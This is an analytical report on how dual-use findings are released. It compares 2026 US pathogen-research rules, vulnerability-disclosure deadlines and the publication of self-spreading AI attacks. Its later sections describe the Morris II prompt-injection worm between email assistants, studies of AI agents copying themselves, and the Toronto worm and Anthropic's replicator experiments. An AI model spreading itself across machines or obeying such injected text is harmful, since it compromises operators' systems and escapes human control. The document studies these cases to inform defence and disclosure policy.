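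Counting from 20 July, these periods end on 18 October and 17 November 2026 and on 16 January 2027. Some accounts count from the public release on 28 July, which makes each date eight days later. In September, NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed every project the agency had flagged under the 2025 order as paused. NIH will lift the suspension only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. Each flagged project must then still go through the new process.

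The executive order required the new policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. The first two deadlines had passed by early December, and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted that nothing had been released. The policy eventually arrived more than ten months late, but the suspension of funding began immediately. A review system that stops work before its reviewers are in place can hold up harmless projects for over a year.

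### Criticism and defence

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, reports that NIH paused 40 projects in 2025. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause the kind of outbreak the order was meant to prevent. Others studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses directly.

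Those pauses were made under the order's definition, which already covered only research that could have significant consequences for society. The 2026 policy defines those consequences more specifically, which might allow many of the tuberculosis projects to resume. But the new definition also has vague terms. The policy bans studies with a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome. After review, a funder may still support work that "could potentially" lead to one. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but does not specify how much more likely the outcome must be for the risk to be substantial.

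Lipsitch made a similar complaint about the whole document. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways agencies might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive." He had cautiously welcomed the executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, so he doesn't object to regulation itself. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. It's hard to know whether she is right about the intention, but the policy seems likely to have that effect anyway, because a scientist who is unsure what is allowed, and who faces a possible five-year ban for getting it wrong, has good reason to choose another topic.

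Gronvall also pointed out that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will show, which is why they do it. Her point applies to any review of proposals, however good its definitions. The rule about stopping work and reporting within 24 hours covers how to handle a surprise in the laboratory, but not what to do with the knowledge. A surprising and dangerous result could still put the government back where it was in late 2011, with a finished finding and no agreed way to publish part of it.

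Others object to the ban itself. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) believes that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather the government pay for safer facilities and training. A critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

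The government says the old system had too many rules and too little enforcement. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, describes the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The office adds that the policy doesn't prohibit medical countermeasures against bioterrorism and isn't intended to stop researchers from doing or publishing basic or applied work. Merging the rules makes it easier to find out whom to ask and what to file, but the standard still isn't clear if a specialist who favours strict controls can't tell how strict it is.

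At the signing of the executive order, Reason reports, Bhattacharya defended the ban by arguing that the research does not protect people from pandemics and might cause one by accident. If he is right about the benefits, little would be lost by deterring some of this research. The dispute over Fouchier's paper gave his doubts some support, since the benefits to surveillance and vaccines were mostly predictions. But the policy covers much more than Fouchier's kind of experiment, and doubts about the value of making flu viruses airborne do not apply to studies of antibodies. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) also asks scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, including those outside the high-risk classes.

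### What it asks of journals

The 2026 policy does very little to regulate publication directly. The U.S. Government suggests that journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and that editors "could consider" giving such manuscripts stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Authors have a duty to provide details only if a journal asks them to declare this kind of work in their cover letters. They must then describe the precautions they took, any steps the funder required to limit information risks, and the status of the university committee's review.

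Most of the influence over publication comes earlier, through the grant. Researchers must consider "informational" risks when they classify a proposal, and the definition of serious consequences for society includes an information hazard, meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. A mitigation plan can cover how the researchers share information, and the funder can make the plan a condition of the grant. A virologist might therefore agree, before starting work, to warn a journal in advance or to withhold certain details. Nobody had made such an agreement with Fouchier or Kawaoka, so people argued about their papers under deadline and with the press watching.

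Universities must also avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of research. The policy has no procedure for deciding when a scientific paper would do that. According to its contents list, the U.S. Government's guidance to the 2024 policy included recommendations on communicating findings responsibly. Agencies could include something similar in their own guidance.

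### The horsepox paper

Some journals had their own arrangements long before 2026. In 2003, editors from leading journals agreed that they could ask for changes to a paper, or refuse it, if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit. The best-known test of such a review since the H5N1 papers came in January 2018, when *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans. They had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature.

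Horsepox isn't thought to be a serious danger to people, but some people worried that the paper might help someone recreate smallpox, which the world eradicated in the 1970s. Noyce and Evans worked at the University of Alberta in Canada. Lederman headed Tonix, the American company that paid for the research and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine from it.

*PLOS ONE* sent the manuscript to its own committee on dual-use research, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics replied that the benefit was small because safer smallpox vaccines already existed, and that a full account would let less skilled people repeat the work. Evans thought earlier work had already made it clear that someone could do this. He had presented the result to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, and newspapers had covered it in 2017. As with Fouchier's talk in Malta, the claim was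 public before any editor decided on the paper, so the committee could affect only the release of the details.

Two other journals, including *Science*, had already turned the paper down. Leaving the decision to journals is a weak safeguard because an author needs only one to accept. Suppose three journals decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of rejecting a paper that should not be published. An author willing to try all three would still have about a 49% chance of getting it published (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). These numbers are invented, and in practice editors may share the same doubts about a paper. But an author can also post a manuscript online without asking any journal.

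The 2018 US rules would not have covered the horsepox work, because the virus was not on the government's list of 15 agents, the funding was private and the laboratory was abroad. The 2026 policy would cover the virus, since bringing back an extinct agent is one of its seven outcomes, but the private funding and foreign laboratory would still put the work outside its scope.

Canada, by contrast, regulates the handling of pathogens no matter who funds the work. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, in full force since December 2015, laboratories need a licence to work with human pathogens above the lowest level of risk, and breaking the law can be a crime. The Act therefore covers privately funded work, but nobody needs a licence to publish a paper about a pathogen. Reviewers can also miss a project's importance. Evans had told the Canadian authorities about the horsepox project beforehand,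 and the WHO committee later wrote that the authorities might not have fully appreciated its significance.

### Private money and computer models

American officials know that there is a gap in the oversight of privately funded research. A university that takes any federal life sciences money must also look for dangerous gain-of-function research in its privately funded work and report it to its main federal funder every year, but the ban on funding doesn't apply to that work. Companies and institutes that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and warned that they may otherwise find it harder to get federal funds later.

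The executive order separately calls for a strategy on research done without federal funding, according to the training company CITI Program. An interagency group will explore further measures, and the government accepts that stopping all such research would require new legislation. In a legal paper, Bloomfield reads the order as already part of a larger effort to use NIH's $48 billion budget to govern all pathogen research in the country, including what scientists do with their own money. The reporting duty is consistent with that reading for universities, which depend on NIH, but it gives the government little leverage over a well-funded company that doesn't.

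The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research. Scientists may use federal money to build models and software, and to design new forms of biological agents on a computer, as long as no country or institution of concern takes part. The ban and the review apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require that online orders for synthetic DNA be screened and recorded.

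The exemption for computer work makes some sense in biology, because a design can't infect anyone until someone makes it, which requires a laboratory and materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. The design of a computer worm, however, may already be a working program.

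## How security researchers release working exploits

Security researchers usually decide for themselves when to publish a working exploit, without a body like the NSABB to advise them. They have argued about it since the 1990s. The custom now is to tell the software's maker first and set a date for telling everyone else, but AI is making that date harder to choose.

### Full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

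Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw as soon as they can. They argue that attackers may already know about it, that publicity forces the vendor (the maker of the software) to act, and that users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Even without a patch, a user who knows about a flaw can switch the product off. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how practitioners defended full disclosure as essential to defenders' awareness, while vendors and emergency response teams preferred coordination.

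Supporters of coordinated disclosure think that publishing before a fix exists needlessly exposes users to attack. They used to believe that the vendor should therefore choose the publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, abandoned that approach after its researchers had tried it for over a decade. Many fixes had taken more than six months, and vendors had never fixed some of the flaws.

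Project Zero (2019) explains that the team set deadlines to give vendors a reason to hurry. Each deadline is in effect a threat of full disclosure, and vendors usually release a patch before the team carries it out. By July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years.

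The case for full disclosure is stronger when users can protect themselves without waiting for the vendor. Operators of AI agents can do this if they already have controls that they haven't switched on.

### From private report to public exploit

The researcher first sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, usually with a proof of concept so that the vendor's engineers can reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report but may not yet agree that the flaw is real. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that delivery, acknowledgement, acceptance and repair need to be measured separately. If nobody answers, the researcher can ask a coordinator, such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, to help reach the people responsible.

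The deadline normally runs from the day of the report, and the vendor uses that time to write, test and release a fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes failed to fully remove the flaw. Some vendors also supply other vendors. A chip maker's patch, for example, doesn't protect phone owners until the phone maker includes it in an update.

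When the fix is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, a short notice that names the affected product and urges users to update. The flaw usually gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Researchers then publish the technical details, followed by the exploit code, though many release the two together.

Attackers can find a flaw before its details are published by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. Project Zero treats a public patch to source code as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw. Users who haven't installed the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before, and in large organisations a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines.

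### Project Zero's timetable

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a vendor that releases a patch on day 47. Users then have 43 days to install it before the details appear, but they would have none if the vendor took all 90 days to release it.

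Under the previous policy, in force since 2021, a vendor that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the patch. The details would have appeared on day 77 for the vendor that patched on day 47, and on day 120 for the one that took 90 days. The new policy is therefore stricter on slow vendors, but for now it gives users of fast vendors more time to install the patch. That will change when the team cuts the wait to 60 days on 2 February 2027, and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

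Silvanovich gives two main reasons for dropping the extra 30 days. Attackers using AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can't negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

If attackers are already using a flaw, the team publishes after seven days. It publishes early if somebody else has made the details public or the vendor asks it to. It may wait longer if disclosure would probably harm many users and a delay would help prevent that. It has done this five times in 12 years, and the longest wait was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. A self-propagating attack might well qualify for such a delay, provided somebody was working on a fix.

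### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing flaws long before publishing their details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that this lets companies that build on the product know that a fix should be coming. The team holds back technical details, proof-of-concept code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

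These notices may help attackers more now than they did in 2025. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of it, in time to exploit it well before the public patch. The name of a large product is a much weaker clue, and Project Zero has kept the early notices under its new policy. But a vague notice about a self-propagating attack would be hard to write, because announcing that an attack spreads between agents through a particular feature already tells readers where to look.

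### When the code comes out

Project Zero normally releases proof-of-concept code along with the technical details. Administrators can use the code to judge which patches are urgent, and security staff can use it to test their defences and learn to recognise an attack. The team argues that an attacker would almost always still have substantial work to do, because the code exploits one flaw and a practical attack needs a chain of several.

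Project Zero accepts that attackers may quickly reuse a "full chain" exploit, which carries out the whole attack. A working worm is always a full chain, because it wouldn't spread if any step were missing. The team's main reason for thinking its own code safe to publish therefore doesn't apply to a complete worm, though it might apply to one component.

Researchers who withhold exploit code worry mostly about people who couldn't write it themselves. Attackers have built worms around exploits that others published. Happe and colleagues argue that if a tool makes misuse much easier and helps defenders less, its makers should keep it private, even though this contradicts the full-disclosure tradition. Other researchers delay publication. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a 30-day gap between a patch and the full technical details, down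 from 45 days.

Withholding the code won't stop a capable attacker. According to VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* (2026), about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the attackers must have got their exploits some other way. AI also helps people write exploits they couldn't have written alone. Much of the growth in published exploit code in 2025 came from AI-generated proofs of concept, although some didn't work.

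### How soon attackers use a flaw

Published figures for the time between disclosure and first exploitation differ, partly because researchers measure from different events. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures from the release of a patch to the first attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Mandiant's averages as 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out.

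Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counts from the day a flaw appears in the CVE catalogue. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its inclusion in a US government list of exploited flaws, and reports a much shorter median, which fell from 8.5 days to 5. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, shows the steepest fall, from a median of 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026, in figures reproduced in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026).

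Some of that last drop may not be real, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 can appear in the data only if attackers exploited it quickly, while they have had eight years to exploit one disclosed in 2018. Grouping flaws by year of disclosure would therefore show shrinking intervals even if attackers' habits never changed. The figures also leave out flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 1.4 newly exploited flaws to its list for every 100 flaws that appeared in the catalogue.

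A longer or shorter deadline would have made no difference for some exploited flaws, because attackers were already using them by the day of publication. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, puts these at 23.6 per cent of exploited flaws in 2024, about 29 per cent in 2025 and 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026.

AI has certainly made faster attacks possible. An article in The Decoder is titled *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, and Silvanovich thinks zero is now a reasonable, if imperfect, estimate of the time from patch to exploit. It is less clear that attackers in general have sped up. Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied a decade of public records covering more than 300,000 flaws. Disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack hadn't noticeably changed.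 Mandiant also doesn't think AI was the direct cause of breaches in 2025.

Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). They attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in attacks on flaws still unknown to vendors.

These findings can all be true, since a few attackers may have become very fast while most have not. Researchers who publish a self-propagating attack should probably plan for the fast ones, because a single attacker could cause the damage by releasing it once.

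### Whether 90 days still makes sense

The security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks the 90-day deadline rests on four assumptions that no longer hold, according to The Decoder. The assumptions were that the finder was probably the only person who knew about the flaw, that anyone else who found it would take their time, that the vendor had a comfortable head start, and that attackers needed days or weeks to learn from a patch.

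The first assumption is probably the most important. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is only about 1.4 per cent, so keeping it secret protects users quite well. If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50 per cent, the chance would be about 16 per cent over 90 days and between 5 and 6 per cent over 30 days.

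Anthropic has seen more flaws rediscovered as models improve. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Project Zero won't set deadlines by severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the expected harm depends on both, and a vendor with few engineers has to choose which flaws to fix first.

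Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving how they handle fixes. They also feared that engineers would fix flaws with deadlines before more serious flaws, or that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. Because of these objections, Project Zero phased the change in over more than a year.

The vendors have a point, since known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). If that doesn't improve, a 30-day deadline will often make the details public while many users are still exposed. Ninety days now looks too long for a web browser whose maker can write a fix in days and send it to everyone, but it may be too short for power station software. Anthropic will still agree on a separate timetable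 with the vendor when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to a technical standard.

### Flaws in AI models and agents

A disclosure deadline is useful only if somebody can fix the flaw. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually remove the faulty code. Retraining a language model can make it less likely to obey a malicious instruction, but often can't guarantee that it won't. Project Zero has defended publishing unfixed flaws partly on the grounds that a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. A flaw in how a model behaves may never be completely fixed, so the published details could remain useful to attackers for years.

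The same malicious text may also work on models from several companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company that receives a report of such a flaw doesn't normally pass it on, so whoever found the flaw has to contact every affected company. Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to report such flaws. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, and for agents, where several parties share responsibility.

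In 2025, Longpre and others proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. In a 2026 paper, the group compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The group's own system, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher fill in one form and choose whether to send it to several developers, coordinators and public registries.

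Sending a report to more people at once would save a lot of work, but it also makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower patches. For most AI flaws, the convenience is probably worth the risk. A researcher reporting a self-propagating attack might do better to send everyone a short warning and give the working text only to those who need it to test a fix.

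### AI companies' own policies

AI companies have separate rules for flaws in their own products and for flaws that their models find in other people's software. Companies were slow to write the rules for their own products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that no company's disclosure policy mentioned AI until late 2018, although public reports of AI incidents go back to 2012.

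Longpre and colleagues found that by 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had programmes for reporting vulnerabilities and allowed some form of public disclosure. But each programme covers only the company's own systems, and it can be hard to tell which attacks qualify. Google divides attacks on prompts into four categories, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, and handles content violations through other channels. If an attack spreads because one company's agent trusts messages from another's, the researcher may not know which programme to use, or whether either will accept the report.

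OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a process of human review and coordinated disclosure for flaws that their models find in other people's software, according to *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*. Anthropic's policy resembles Project Zero's, with a deadline for each report and a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of the previous 30. The new deadlines won't apply to flaws that no person has reviewed.

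Anthropic hasn't always met its own deadlines. Garrity complained that the company had added nothing to its public list of disclosures since the list launched in May 2026, although more than 150 findings had passed their deadline. In November the company confirmed that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have protected users of slow-moving projects. But vendors who see deadlines slip have less reason to hurry, which is the problem Project Zero introduced deadlines to solve.

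### Export controls on intrusion software

Researchers often have to report flaws to people in other countries, and sending exploit code abroad can count as an export. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods among about 40 countries. In 2013 its members added intrusion software to the controlled items, aiming to restrict exports of offensive security tools. Happe and colleagues describe how the controls also hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

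Researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors objected to the control between 2015 and 2017, and the United States declined to adopt it as originally written. The members then narrowed it by exempting technical information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

That exemption helps a researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign vendor. It is less clearly useful to one who wants to send a working worm to a colleague abroad to compare defences, because the colleague isn't responsible for fixing anything. The European Union controls intrusion software under a 2021 regulation, which replaced the one the Dutch government had applied to Fouchier's paper. The courts left that case unresolved, so a European author can't use it to determine whether a paper on a self-propagating attack would need a licence.

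## How demonstrations of self-spreading AI attacks have been released

Researchers who have demonstrated self-spreading AI attacks since 2024 have often had no single vendor to notify and no standing body to advise them on what to publish. With an ordinary flaw, a researcher can tell the vendor and set a deadline. Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, concluded that research like theirs needed new institutional processes. They kept their code private, although the first group to face the problem had published its code.

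### Early demonstrations

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a malicious text that spread from one AI email assistant to another. They named it after the 1988 Morris worm. They tested it on assistants they had set up themselves, using models from Google and OpenAI, among others. They told both companies about the work and made their code public.

Telling the two companies was in keeping with coordinated disclosure, but neither could have fixed the problem with a patch because, according to the researchers, the fault lay in the design of the applications built around the models. Every developer of an email assistant would have had to act, and publishing was the practical way to reach them all. That is a good reason to publish the claim and some defensive advice, but a weaker reason to publish the code. Still, developers could use the code to test their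 own products, and probably few people in 2024 let an AI assistant send email without checking it, which would have limited the harm.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied the narrower question of whether an AI agent could make a running copy of itself without human help. In December 2024 they reported that one open-weight model had done so in five of ten trials and another in nine. In a larger study in March 2025, 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded. The researchers published success rates for named models and presented the results as a warning that governments should act on.

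These experiments raised fewer problems for publication because the models did not have to break into anything, so the researchers had no flaw to report and no vendor's fix to wait for. Guan and colleagues accept that such replication studies show an emerging ability, but point out that the studies do not test whether an AI system can spread by taking over other people's machines.

*AgentWorm*, which first appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, involved an attack on other systems. The paper presents the claim, the measurements and a survey of operators' settings. Operators needed the paper most, and as with Morris II, there were too many of them to warn privately.

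### What the Toronto team measured

The Toronto worm, made public on 2 June 2026, posed a harder version of the problem because it attacked ordinary computers and carried with it an open-weight model that no AI company controlled.

The team tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, with nobody directing it. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8 per cent of the network. It took about five days to reach half the machines.

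Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, which doesn't match their other figures. If it took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines, the share is 70 per cent. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified gives 73.8 per cent. The error is small and doesn't affect the 61.8 per cent, but Goldman (2026) repeated it in Fortune, writing in *A new AI-powered computer worm* that the worm had broken into nearly three-quarters of the machines. Readers can catch the error because the team published detailed measurements, which is a modest argument for including them even when the code stays private.

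The worm also used publicly available information to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with those flaws. This suggests that a worm of this kind could use a newly published exploit without waiting for a person to adapt it.

The test network was much easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or an intrusion detection system. The team acknowledges this and says the results show how well the worm can reason about realistic flaws, but not whether it could find a few weak machines in a well-defended network or survive once defenders were looking for it.

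### Who knew before the paper came out

The team put its discussion of dual-use risk before the introduction. According to that statement, the researchers sought guidance before release through a university process involving several offices, and also told several Government of Canada entities about the threat. The University of Toronto describes those consulted outside the university as national science, security and defence bodies. The researchers invited other governments to contact them directly.

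These conversations shaped how the team contained the worm, how it reviewed the paper and what it decided to publish. Some of the advice probably came before the experiments ended, since it affected containment, whereas the NSABB advised on the H5N1 papers after those experiments had ended. The Canadian officials heard about the worm before the finding was public, so in principle they could have advised against publishing anything.

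But outsiders can't tell how much the consultation achieved, because the statement doesn't name the government bodies, say when they learned of the work, or summarise their advice. Officials may have had months to prepare or only a few days, and they may have asked for larger cuts than the team made. There could be good reasons not to name a security agency, but the dates alone would have shown how much warning defenders received. The statement also doesn't mention anyone outside the team who had the power to stop the paper. The NSABB had no such power either, but it eventually published the reasons on both sides of its vote.

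Coordinated disclosure with software vendors would have done little here, because the worm relied mainly on known flaws and on mistakes such as weak passwords, which vendors cannot patch. Network operators were the people who could act, but the team's analysis of who had a stake in the research does not list them separately. It lists the research team, the research community and the public, and describes the public mainly as relying on the team to keep the worm contained. A hospital's network administrator also has an interest in the paper as a possible victim who needs to know what to fix first.

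The paper was under academic peer review when the team released it. Nicolas Papernot, who leads the laboratory, said he felt compelled to go public as early as possible so that researchers, policymakers and the public could protect themselves. He also said it was well understood that others were working on such worms behind closed doors. If he is right, the warning was more urgent, but cutting details from the paper protected people less, because the attackers who worried him most were already at work. Cutting details could still hold back people who hadn't started.

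### What the team held back

Guan and colleagues removed three kinds of detail from the public version:

- parts of the method, including how the worm's reasoning was organised
- the software around the language model, including most of the tools it could use
- details of the experiments that readers didn't need, such as the names of machines in the laboratory

The last of these protects the laboratory more than the public. Only the research team has access to the source code, the agent's configuration and the experimental data. The team also asked university officials to help defend its equipment, since someone who stole the code would not need the paper.

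The researchers considered how each possible cut would affect other people's ability to understand the threat. They wanted the evidence to be credible enough for scientific scrutiny without giving much help to someone building malware. The published paper therefore states the claim, outlines how the worm works and reports the results at length. It also gives defensive advice, such as dividing networks into smaller sections, making users and machines prove their identity at every step, and watching for certain patterns of activity. The researchers did not release the code or, at that point, the test environment.

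The team also limited what it built. It didn't design the worm to hide, and it rejected improvements that would have made the worm harder to notice unless they were needed to show that the threat was real. This is a more dependable precaution than editing a paper afterwards, because nobody can leak or steal a feature that was never built. But it makes the defensive advice less useful, since the signs of intrusion described in the paper come from a worm that didn't try to hide. The authors warn that a real attacker's worm might not produce those signs.

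### The plans for the code and the test network

The team promised to make the test environment freely available and document its containment practices "upon publication". It was also working with the university on a way for researchers to request the worm itself. Applicants would need to have a defensive purpose, pass a vetting check, and agree to terms for using the material.

Both promises were still plans on 2 June. The paper was under peer review, so "publication" most likely meant acceptance by a journal or conference, in which case the timing of the first promise would depend on reviewers. The second depended on the university. The statement gives no deadline for either and doesn't specify who would vet applicants, what would disqualify them, or whether researchers outside Canada could apply. The team does say that any access would have to stay within legal limits. The WHO's meeting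 on H5N1 struggled to resolve very similar questions, and the lack of a private channel became an argument for publishing everything. The Toronto team instead released its paper before the channel existed and withheld the code in the meantime.

This order of release means that researchers who want to compare defences against this kind of worm, but have neither the worm nor the test network, must build both. That takes time, and it means another laboratory runs a self-spreading program, perhaps with weaker containment. Releasing the test network early would reduce that risk and add little danger, because the network contains simulated machines with flaws that are mostly well known. An attacker could rehearse on it, as on any test network, but an attacker able to build such a worm could probably also build 33 virtual machines.

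Guan and colleagues want other groups to have more guidance than they had. They recommend that independent experts review the containment plan for such experiments separately from the scientific paper, with minimum requirements for isolating the network, monitoring it and shutting the experiment down. They also call for shared criteria on what to redact, drawing on biosecurity review and coordinated disclosure.

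### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Zhou and Freeman, who work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, published their report on the company's website on 12 October. They claimed that small AI models might be able to copy themselves across household devices within months. Their evidence came from several experiments, none of which contained a complete worm.

In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on most of the hardware tested. In another, a model with 26 billion parameters was spread across 15 Android TV boxes. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) puts the price of the boxes at about $55 each, or about $825 for the set. The set produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. A worm running that slowly might still spread, but defenders would have plenty of time to notice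 it.

The third experiment tested copying from machine to machine. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a firewalled network of eight cloud machines, each imitating an Android device. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The authors call the result an upper bound because the imitation devices required no login. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the copying ran on a separate server.

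The forecast combines these results. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already carry out many of the individual steps, but they made mistakes when they tried to complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Replicators carrying their own small model might follow soon after. According to Saxton, Zhou and Freeman state, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

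The report included the claim, the measured results and some general advice. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to spread through and to prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". The report also named the open-weight model that succeeded, which probably revealed little of use to attackers, since they would presumably have started with the strongest models available.

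The Toronto researchers built a working worm and limited the danger by removing details from their account of it. Zhou and Freeman instead reported on the parts before anyone had shown them working together on real household devices, so there was no complete worm of that kind to withhold. Publishing at this stage also warns defenders sooner, but readers have to accept a forecast, and many of the people who responded to the report did not.

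### How people reacted

The security specialists Goldman interviewed received the Toronto paper fairly warmly. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, compared it to the Morris worm and said it should be a wake-up call to the industry. He thought it mattered more than Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws. The Toronto worm ran on a much weaker model that anyone could download. Ari Herbert-Voss, the chief executive of the security company RunSybil, said that organisations that still patch at human speed would fall behind.

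They disagreed about what defenders should do with the warning. McGraw thought the main problem was money, because security staff mostly know what to do but can't afford it. Herbert-Voss thought most organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix, and need to work out which ones would give an attacker control. His point raises doubt about how much a general warning can achieve. An organisation with thousands of unfixed flaws doesn't learn from the Toronto paper which to fix first, and the paper's measurements come from a network where every machine was vulnerable.

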